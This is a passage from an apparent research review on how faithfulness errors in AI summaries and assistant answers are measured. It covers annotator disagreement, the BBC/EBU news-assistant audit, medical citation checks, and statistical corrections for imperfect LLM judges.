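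The study used four existing collections in which people had given each summary one overall verdict. Five language models then judged every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). If a summary's three sentences are judged 1, 1 and 0, the strict rule takes the lowest value, 0, while the average is 0.67. People's overall verdicts should correlate more strongly with the lowest value if they follow the strict rule, and with the average if they go by a general impression.

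In two of the collections, the average gave a stronger correlation than the lowest value for all five models. In one of these, AggreFact-Other, the most accurate model's correlations were 0.24 for the average and 0.19 for the lowest value. In the other two collections, the average did better for three of the five models.

Errors by the models could explain such a pattern, because one false alarm is enough to reject a summary under the strict rule. A model that wrongly flags one faithful sentence in ten would reject 27% of fully faithful three-sentence summaries, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors the test can tolerate, and had a person label 492 sentences to measure the models' error rates. All the models were within the limit.

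For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries with a favourable overall verdict in which all five models had found an unfaithful sentence. These made up 40% of the favourably judged summaries in AggreFact-Other and between 2% and 14% in the other collections. A person then checked 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

The HaluEval collection is weak evidence about human readers. Zhang and colleagues treat its verdicts as human, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator. Without HaluEval, the person checking flagged sentences confirmed 37 of 51 (73%), and AggreFact-Other is the only collection in which the results for all five models go in the same direction. The remaining collections still support the finding that people overlook local errors, but with fewer texts than the headline result suggests.

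The choice of rule can matter more than the difference between good and bad models. Suppose 6% of a model's sentences are unfaithful, as with GPT-5 in VeriGray, and each summary has five sentences. Ding and colleagues found that an unfaithful sentence is a weak predictor of whether the next one is unfaithful, so the errors can be treated as independent.

| Rule for calling a summary unfaithful | Share of summaries |
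|---|---|
| At least one sentence is unfaithful | 1 − 0.94⁵ = 27% |
| More than half of the sentences are unfaithful | 0.2% |

A checker who judges by general impression would produce a figure somewhere between these. Asking for a verdict on each sentence removes most of this uncertainty, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within sentences. People had judged some sentences faithful even though they contained a small unsupported claim.

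### When a correct addition counts as an error

A study of short answers to factual questions shows most clearly how much the rule on outside knowledge can matter. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) compares two definitions of a hallucination, the usual term for an unsupported or false statement by a model. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is false.

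The definitions differ on whether a correct addition counts as a hallucination. One question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered "Melbourne" and added that the city is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. That is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

People labelled 900 answers using the second definition, and could look up facts that the reference did not cover. Two of them independently labelled the same 300 answers and agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.81. This is higher than the kappa FaithBench's annotators reached even after discussion, but short answers are easier to judge than summaries.

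Valjakka and colleagues then tested the effect of additions directly. They took 140 answers that both people had accepted and had a language model delete everything except the core answer, without changing the remaining words. People checked the results and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged both versions of each answer by the first definition.

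| Verdict on the full answer | Verdict on the core answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Hallucination | 28 |
| Hallucination | Acceptable | 45 |
| Acceptable | Hallucination | 4 |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 61 |

The model called 52.9% of the full answers hallucinations (73 of 138), compared with 23.2% of the core answers (32 of 138). These verdicts are false alarms only under the second definition. The model had been given the first, under which many of its verdicts on the full answers were correct, because the reference did not support the additions. Something else must explain the 32 core answers it still rejected.

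This effect is probably not the same size for summaries. A reference answer of one or two words supports almost no other claims, while FaithBench's passages average 300 words. Someone checking a summary may also want to catch additions even when they are correct, since readers expect a summary to tell them what the source contains.

The experiment also shows that a written rule may not be enough. For each definition, Valjakka and colleagues gave several models the same instructions. The table shows how many answers each model labeled as hallucinations, out of the 499 that people had accepted.

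| Model | Told to flag unsupported claims | Told to flag only contradicted or false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% |

The first instruction was to treat the reference as the truth and ignore outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 apparently applied this literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted most correct details that were missing from the reference. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why they differed. The second instruction explicitly stated that a correct detail is not a hallucination just because the reference omits it, and the three models then behaved much more alike. These models are mostly newer than those whose summaries people checked for VeriGray, but here they acted as judges, so the results do not show whether newer models write more faithful summaries.

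### Separating mistakes from real variation

Researchers have studied the same kind of judgment for longer under the name natural language inference, in which people decide whether one statement follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreement on this task very often persisted both when more people judged the same pair of statements and when they saw more of the surrounding text. If the disagreement came from random mistakes, more judgments should have made one answer clearly more common than the others. If it came from missing context, more text should have brought readers closer to agreement.

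This rules out careless errors as the main explanation for the disagreement on those pairs. It does not show that the words have two meanings, because readers who differ over how much background knowledge to assume would also stay divided, no matter how many people answered or how much text they saw.

Readers' reasons for their answers can distinguish between these explanations. In *VariErr NLI*, four people gave reasons for their answers and later judged those reasons. Chew and colleagues point out that the second round took place two months after the first and that the annotators did not know whose reasons they were reading. Each annotator judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, for a total of 7,732 judgments. Researchers can therefore see whether people still accept their own reasoning once they have forgotten it, and whether others accept it.

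Three summary sentences from VeriGray show what this procedure could reveal about faithfulness. For the sentence about the green jacket, one checker might write that the document never mentions winning the Masters, and another that a green jacket means a Masters win. Each could accept the other's reason as true and see that they disagree only about what a checker may assume. For the sentence about the relocated factory, one checker would take the year as the date of the protests and the other as the date of the move. Both readings are valid, and a rule about outside knowledge would not settle which is right. For the sentence about the golfer who supposedly tied a record with two holes-in-one, a checker who had accepted it would probably withdraw the verdict on learning that the record was for five.

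### What a rule on outside knowledge could settle

VeriGray's figures suggest that disagreement about faithfulness is mostly about what outside knowledge a checker may use, which a rule can settle, and seldom about what the words mean. Out-Dependent sentences outnumber ambiguous ones by more than nine to one. The study of short answers supports this, since a clearer rule about correct additions removed most of the false alarms from two of the three models above.

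The other evidence gives less support to the idea that outside knowledge explains the disagreement. In the meeting summaries, meaning and context account for 63% of the ambiguous sentences and implicit reasoning for only 29%. Some of that reasoning uses only the source, so outside knowledge accounts for less than 29%. In FaithBench, agreement (alpha) was lower when annotators had to distinguish questionable statements than benign ones, although the benign label is the one that depends on general knowledge. This comparison is rough because some disputes over questionable statements also involve outside knowledge, such as the one about the plant's last explosion.

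Outside knowledge is a common source of disagreement, and a rule about its use could remove much of that disagreement. The claim that disputes over wording are rare has much weaker support. It depends on a figure of under 1%, which two people reached by reviewing each other's work. Independent linguists who looked for such cases found many more.

Readers can agree on the facts and on what a word means and still disagree about whether the word fits. One of FaithBench's examples has a source in which 55% of a university's undergraduates come from the same state, 23% of its students belong to minorities and some come from 90 different countries. The summary calls the student body diverse. Readers could differ over whether the figures are high enough for that, just as two coders could differ over whether a manifesto passage is strongly pro-labour. Bao and colleagues call the statement benign,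 but there is no fact to look up that would confirm it.

To test directly whether a more specific rule reduces disagreement, researchers could randomly assign checkers to two groups and give both the same summaries. One group would get a rule with examples, such as that checkers may use outside facts to interpret the source but not to add to it. The other would get only the usual request to flag unsupported statements. All checkers would work alone and give reasons for their judgments. Comparing agreement in the two groups would show how much the rule helped, and the reasons would show what checkers still disagreed about.

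Readers of many published evaluations cannot tell which rule the checkers followed. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people looked for hallucinations, about half of them in summaries. Five gave no definition of a hallucination, 18 did not provide their guidelines, and only six gave the checkers' examples. Eleven did not make clear what the checkers had compared the text with. Twenty-seven reported no agreement figure, and only two reported low agreement, perhaps because researchers who find low agreement tend to leave it out.

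## Audits of AI assistants, and how often people misquote sources

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a report on an audit it had run with the BBC. The EBU reported that 45% of the answers AI assistants gave to questions about the news had at least one significant issue. On its website, the EBU says the result shows that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". The 45% supports this claim about faithfulness only if the journalists who checked the answers were looking for unfaithful statements and applied the same standard.

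### The BBC and EBU audit

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 3,062 answers, including answers to extra questions that some broadcasters added. The headline figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

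The journalists rated each answer on several criteria, choosing between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know".

| Criterion | Answers with significant issues |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Context that a non-expert needs | 14% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% |
| Adding opinions to the broadcaster's content | 6% of the answers that used it |
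| Any of these | 45% |

Counting lesser issues as well, 81% of the answers had a problem. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would have been considerably lower, at about 34%.

### One rating for each answer

The 271 journalists rated about 11 answers each. For every assistant, the number of ratings in the appendix equals the number of answers, so each answer has one recorded rating. The EBU gives no figure for agreement between journalists and could not have calculated one from these data. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which may be why nobody rated the answers twice.

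A significant inaccuracy was one that "could materially mislead the reader", while a lesser one would not. Two careful journalists could disagree about whether the same error would mislead anyone. Another 36% of the answers had only lesser issues, and if stricter journalists had called the issues in a quarter of those answers significant, the share of answers with significant issues would have been 54% instead of 45%.

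To make the ratings consistent, the EBU gave journalists written and video briefings, with examples of significant and lesser issues for every criterion. Afterwards, a team at each broadcaster checked whether the significant issues had clear evidence and were correctly classified, consulting the original journalist where necessary, and a central team went over the data again. These checks would have removed many false alarms. The EBU describes no similar review of the answers that journalists had passed, so significant issues the journalists missed probably stayed out of the count.

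The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but if all had the same underlying rate of 45%, chance alone would put nearly all of them between about 35% and 55%. The assistants may have done worse in some languages or with some broadcasters' websites. The EBU also accepts that journalists probably interpreted the scale differently, despite the briefings. Having every broadcaster rate a few of the same translated answers would have helped to separate these causes, as vignettes do in expert surveys.

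The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer, which kept their expectations about particular assistants from biasing the comparison. They had expert knowledge of the source, but they also had a reason to be strict, because they knew that a machine had written the answer and might have misused their own employer's work.

### Separating unfaithful answers from other faults

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Only the second concerns faithfulness, but the EBU's sourcing criterion covers all three. Two assistants, for example, cited a website that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. An answer could represent such a site accurately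 and still have a serious sourcing problem.

Missing links explain much of Gemini's poor result. The EBU counted every answer without a link to specific content as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. In total, 72% of its answers had significant sourcing issues, so about 30% had them despite including such a link. A reader cannot check an answer that has no links, but the answer may still represent its sources accurately.

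The other criteria also mix different faults.

| Assistant's statement | What the source contains | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" | A BBC article from 2006 | Outdated: the statement may match the article but is wrong about 2025 |
| US tariffs on Canada and Mexico cover "fentanyl-related items" | The tariffs are a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking | Unfaithful and false |
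| Climate change intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" weather disasters | Researchers recorded 219, analysed 29 and found an effect in 25 | Unfaithful, though the EBU gives it as an example of missing context |

The last mistake is serious because it turns a finding about 86% of the disasters that researchers had analysed into one about 11%. A study that counted only the accuracy criterion could miss the mistake.

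Competent readers could dispute some of the other examples. ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, citing a Swiss broadcaster's report that the EU was reluctant to criticise the country. The EBU considers these opposites, but an institution can raise concerns repeatedly and still be reluctant to criticise. A second journalist might have called the statement unsupported rather than contradicted. ChatGPT also said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Spain's public broadcaster called the difference a very relevant nuance, but others might accept "experience" as a paraphrase.

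The EBU's closest figure to a misrepresentation rate is 15%, much lower than 45%. It is the share of answers referring to the broadcaster's content as a source that contained significant inaccuracies in presenting it, including altered quotes. The figure excludes unfaithful statements that were true but missing from the source, because journalists considered misrepresentation only when they had already found a significant inaccuracy. It also excludes misreadings of other sources, such as the White House page on tariffs.

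A more detailed audit could report these faults separately. The BBC/EBU toolkit published with the results already lists invented links, inaccessible sources and unverifiable sourcing claims as different errors. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a method for this with assistants that search the web. The method splits each answer into small claims, checks whether the cited pages support each one, and separately rates whether those pages are credible.

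### Whether the assistants had improved

The BBC had published a similar study in February 2025, using answers from December 2024. Only the BBC's own results allow a comparison with the later audit. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 14-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

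The questions in the second audit may also have been easier. The organisers had to choose them further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly. The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones, which could have hidden some improvement. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

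The EBU (2025) said when it announced the results that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The published figures cover free versions of the assistants from mid-2025. ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5 by that October, so the figures are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

### Doctors who checked medical citations

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, measured agreement between the human checkers. They built SourceCheckup, in which GPT-4 wrote 1,200 medical questions from web pages and five models answered them with sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every cited source. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it.

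Three doctors checked GPT-4's verdicts on 284 pairs of statements and sources.

| Comparison | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor with another | 83% to 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 with one doctor | 81% to 88% | 85% |
| One doctor with the doctors' majority verdict | 90% to 95% | 93% |
| GPT-4 with the doctors' majority verdict | | 88% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs as well as experts by comparing its agreement with the majority of doctors to the doctors' agreement with each other. This favors GPT-4, because a majority vote removes many individual slips, so agreement with a majority is usually higher than agreement with one person. GPT-4 agreed with a single doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, which is a fairer comparison. Comparing GPT-4's agreement with the majority to each doctor's would also be unfair, because each doctor's vote helped decide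 the majority.

These figures also show how often the doctors were divided. With only two possible verdicts, three doctors either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If u is the share of cases on which they were unanimous, then:

u + (1 − u) / 3 = 0.852

This gives u = 0.78, so the doctors disagreed on about 22% of the cases, or roughly 63 of the 284. Some of these disagreements must be slips, and nobody asked the doctors to reconsider. The doctors also appear to have seen GPT-4's verdict before giving their own, so they might have disagreed more without it.

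The best of the five models, GPT-4 with web search, cited sources that supported 69% of its statements, but only 54% of its answers were fully supported. More than 20% of its answers cited no source. If those answers were of average length, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points of unsupported statements, and about 13% of the statements in the answers with sources were unsupported. All these models date from January 2024 or earlier.

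Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had flagged as unsupported, and confirmed that 105 were. GPT-4's flags were usually right, but this review, like the EBU's quality check, did not measure how many errors went unflagged.

### Conclusions broader than the source's

A summary can also misrepresent a study by overgeneralizing its conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They asked three specific questions about each summary instead of whether it was accurate in general. They checked whether it dropped a limit on whom the result applied to, changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

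In one example, researchers reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. The summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The first statement describes what happened in a trial, and the second applies to coffee drinkers generally. Coders can identify a change of tense more easily than they can decide whether a reader would be misled. But many readers would accept the coffee summary, so a coding rule based on tense may count some sentences as misrepresentations when those readers would not. Peters and Chin-Yee themselves say that broad generalisations are sometimes justified and useful.

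They calculated each model's rate by subtracting the number of original texts with broad conclusions from the number of summaries with them. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, so its rate was 45%. Across different instructions, the rates for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B ranged from 26% to 73%. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies generally made the problem worse.

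Subtraction can hide errors, as it does in a party's left-right score. When Claude 2 summarized 200 abstracts, it broadened the conclusions of 10 and narrowed those of 13. Subtracting the narrowed summaries from the broadened ones gives a net rate of about zero, although 23 summaries changed the scope of the original.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human specialists, who had summarized 100 medical articles for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, but the specialists' summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. A ratio of odds can be much larger than the ratio of frequencies. If 40% of the specialists' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, the models' share would be 76%, or about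 twice as high. The specialists were writing for other experts, so the result might be different for press releases or newspaper articles.

### How often authors misquote their sources

Researchers have checked quotations in medical papers since the 1980s. A quotation here means any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% are wrong in some way and 8.0% are seriously wrong, and they found no improvement over four decades.

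In a serious error, the source does not support the claim at all. One paper, for instance, described the memory of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes claims that cite a review article instead of the original research. Many researchers count these as errors, although the review may well support the claim.

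Individual studies differ so much that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Part of the difference comes from whether researchers divide the number of errors by the number of references or by the number of quotations. Authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so 20 errors among 100 references would be a rate of 20% per reference but 12.8% per quotation. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a total error rate of 25.4% from 28 studies. When Jergas and Baethge later estimated the number of quotations for studies that had counted only references, the rate for the same 28 studies was 17.0%.

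Only seven of the 46 studies reported how well their checkers agreed. The average kappa in those seven was 0.73, which is between Krippendorff's two benchmarks. Agreement may be better for serious errors than for minor ones. The other 39 studies might have had lower agreement, but most studies used two independent checkers.

Political scientists often leave out agreement figures too, despite their long experience of coding. In a review published in *Political Studies Review*, 30% of the articles from 2010 to 2024 that used human coding gave none.

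### Comparing human and model error rates

The table shows that the 8% of quotations that medical authors get seriously wrong and the 45% of assistants' answers with significant issues have too little in common to compare directly.

| Source | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Answer | Any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU | Answer that refers to the broadcaster's content | Significant inaccuracy in presenting it | 15% |
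| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 with web search | Statement | No cited source supports it | 31% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 with web search | Answer | At least one unsupported statement | 46% |
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotation in a medical paper | Serious error | 8% |
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotation in a medical paper | Any error | 17% |

Counting errors per answer rather than per quotation can by itself account for a large difference in error rates. GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer. If a passage by a human author contains six quotations, each with an 8% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.92⁶, or 39%. That is close to the EBU's figure, even though the error rate per quotation is still 8%.

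This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster in the work of careless authors. They clearly clustered in GPT-4's answers. With 69% of statements supported and six statements per answer, only about 11% of answers would be fully supported if errors were independent, but 54% were. Researchers should therefore count errors per statement for both people and models, instead of converting one kind of rate into the other.

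Comparing error rates also requires a shared definition of an error. Medical checkers look only at claims that already have a reference, so they don't count missing references as errors, whereas missing references count heavily against Gemini in the EBU's audit. Medical checkers call a misquotation serious if it departs far from its source, while the EBU's journalists considered the effect on the reader. A small mistake in a death toll could therefore be minor by the first standard and significant by the second.

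Even when two error rates use the same unit and definition, a specialist citing research in a familiar field has an easier task than an assistant answering questions about breaking news. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations make errors of the kind it studied, but it gives no rate for journalists. To obtain one, researchers could ask journalists to answer the same 30 questions from the same archives, under a realistic time limit. Checkers would judge the human and AI answers in random order without knowing who wrote them, since a reader's beliefs about an author can influence the verdict. At least two people would need to check each answer independently, and researchers would still need to correct both error rates for the checkers' mistakes.

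## Calculating a misrepresentation rate from imperfect judgments

A checker who misses some errors and raises some false alarms will usually report the wrong misrepresentation rate, even after reading thousands of sentences. Researchers who know how often the checker makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true rate from the share of sentences flagged. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

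### Correcting the flagged rate

Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful sentences that a checker flags, and specificity is the share of faithful sentences that the checker leaves unflagged. The flagged sentences are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

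true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The VeriGray collection provides accuracy figures for judge models, which are language models that decide whether another model's output is faithful. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 their definitions and compared its verdicts with the human labels. GPT-5 identified 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences, which is its sensitivity. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 82.5%, so its specificity was 2 × 82.5 − 71.0 = 94.0%.

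If GPT-5 judged 1,000 sentences of which 60 were unfaithful, it would on average produce these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 43 | 17 | 60 |
| Faithful | 56 | 884 | 940 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

GPT-5 would flag 9.9% of the sentences, although only 6% are unfaithful. About 43% of its flags would be correct, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags among 940 faithful sentences. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.099 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.71 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.039 / 0.65 = 6%.

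Other judges would report very different rates for the same 1,000 sentences. The table shows the rates implied by the accuracies that Ding and colleagues measured. In the last row, GPT-5 could also consult web pages that the annotators had collected.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 99.5% | 1.7% | 73% |
| QwQ 32B | 48.0% | 98.2% | 4.6% | 63% |
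| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 9.9% | 43% |
| GPT-5 with web pages | 72.0% | 95.2% | 8.8% | 49% |

Someone who compared uncorrected rates from two studies could therefore mistake a change of judge for a change in the model.

Newer judges may be more accurate, but researchers have to measure this on the task they care about. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If a judge did equally well on summaries and the true misrepresentation rate were 6%, about 63% of its flags would be correct.

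### How precise the corrected rate is

When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity. If GPT-5 flags 9.9% of sentences, changing its specificity by one percentage point moves the estimate more than changing its sensitivity by ten points.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 93% | 4.5% |
| 71% | 94% | 6.0% |
| 71% | 95% | 7.4% |
| 61% | 94% | 7.1% |
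| 81% | 94% | 5.2% |

Researchers estimate specificity from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. VeriGray contains about 1,500 faithful sentences, so the estimate of GPT-5's specificity has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that combines this uncertainty with the uncertainty from the sentences being judged. With a simple version of this formula, the 95% interval around the 6% estimate is about ±1.8 percentage points, even if GPT-5 judges an unlimited number of sentences.

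Most calibration sets are much smaller. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful sentences for calibration and 1,000 sentences to judge, the margin is about ±7 points, so the true rate could be anything from 0% to 13%. A person checking 200 random sentences from the model's own output, without the judge, would have a margin of only about ±3.3 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels would give alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. A judge is most useful when the true rate is near 50%, and a good summariser's error rate is far below that.

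The formula can also give an impossible negative rate, which happens when a judge flags fewer sentences than its false alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the estimate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 finds fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. No correction can recover a rate when the judge flags nothing. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions missed all 23 defects that people confirmed in one batch.

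### When people dispute the right answer

Sensitivity and specificity are defined only if each sentence has a correct verdict. Ding and colleagues removed the sentences they had labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous before calculating these accuracies. They had also used GPT-5, among other models, to look for labelling mistakes, so some labels may have moved towards its verdicts.

A judge also has to label the disputed sentences that Ding and colleagues removed, which made up about 16% of GPT-5's own summaries. If a judge with GPT-5's accuracy accepted all of these, it would flag 8.9% of all sentences, and the corrected rate would be 4.5%. If it flagged 30% of the disputed sentences, the corrected rate would be 11.9%. The human labels give a rate of 6% if checkers can use outside knowledge and up to 22% if they can't, so the corrected rate might not match either figure.

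The same problem occurs with real verdicts on the FaithBench collection. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini judge all 750 summaries. For each summary, they gave it the human annotations of the other nine summaries of the same passage.

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
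| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The judge flagged 421 summaries, or 56%. To correct this figure, researchers must decide how to treat the 151 questionable and benign summaries when they measure the judge's accuracy.

| Questionable and benign summaries | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as acceptable | 81% | 72% | 53% |
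| Left out | 81% | 87% | 63% |
| Counted as errors | 72% | 87% | 73% |

The judge's flags are the same in all three rows. Because the calibration set is the whole collection, the first and last corrected rates reproduce the human counts under a lenient and a strict rule. Leaving out the disputed summaries, as researchers often do, gives a rate that follows neither rule.

Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people do not disagree, or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. Under that assumption, the correction estimates the rate the procedure would give if people checked everything. A larger calibration set makes this estimate more precise, but it cannot show that the procedure gave the right reading of a disputed sentence.

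### Reporting bounds

Researchers can instead report two rates, one that counts disputed items as acceptable and one that counts them as errors. These rates are 53% and 73% for FaithBench, and 6% and 22% for GPT-5's sentences in VeriGray. The gap between them narrows when researchers settle part of the dispute, for example by deciding whether checkers may use outside knowledge. Unlike a confidence interval, it does not narrow as people check more sentences. Each rate also has its own sampling error, which researchers should report separately.

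Readers should give reasons for their judgments, and a sentence should count as disputed only if the reasons on both sides hold up on review. If the upper bound instead included every sentence that any reader flagged, it would include readers' mistakes and rise as more readers were added. For example, if each reader mistakenly flags 2% of faithful sentences, five readers working independently will put at least one flag on 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of them.

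### Letting readers accept more than one answer

Readers who must choose between "faithful" and "unfaithful" cannot report that both are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters select every answer they consider reasonable. It separates three causes of variation in ratings: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and how raters choose when they find several answers acceptable but may give only one.

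Forcing readers to choose one answer can change a result a great deal. For example, 40% of readers might consider a sentence clearly faithful, 20% clearly unfaithful, and 40% might accept both answers.

| How readers who accept both answers choose | Forced verdicts of "unfaithful" |
|---|---|
| "Faithful" nine times in ten | 20% + 4% = 24% |
| "Unfaithful" nine times in ten | 20% + 36% = 56% |

A majority vote would pass the sentence in the first case and reject it in the second, although the readers' opinions are the same. If readers could select both answers, 20% would select only "unfaithful" and 60% would select it either alone or with the other answer. These figures are the lower and upper bounds for this sentence.

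A judge model may also resolve such cases differently from people, which makes it look inaccurate even if it recognises the same readings. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allowed for several reasonable answers. They did not test faithfulness, but faithfulness checkers also have to choose one answer when several are reasonable.

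Adding a "maybe" option gives the same information if raters always use it when both answers are reasonable. FaithBench's "questionable" label was similar, but its annotators were not instructed as strictly. With either method, a tired rater may use the extra option to avoid thinking about a hard sentence, so asking for reasons would still help.

### Testing whether a model can replace a human checker

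*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with individual people, so it doesn't need a correct answer for each item. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one person at a time and check, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. Because people cost more, the model can do slightly worse and still count as the better choice, with a recommended allowance of 20 percentage points when the people are experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people by this standard, after a correction for running several tests.

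On SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by experts, none of six models passed the test overall when given no examples in the instructions. Most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency with the source, the quality closest to faithfulness.

The basic version is unsuitable for rare errors. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 sentences and mark six as unfaithful. A model that flags nothing matches them on the other 94, so it trails each expert by only six points. That is well within the allowance, so the model passes without finding a single error. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which anyone testing a faithfulness judge should use.

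*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which works even when different people have labelled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. In the example above, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.48, so the model that flags nothing would fail.

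Across 18 models and 20 collections, models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On SummEval, alpha among the people was 0.60. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65, but replacing one with either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.54 or 0.52, a larger drop than the test allows.

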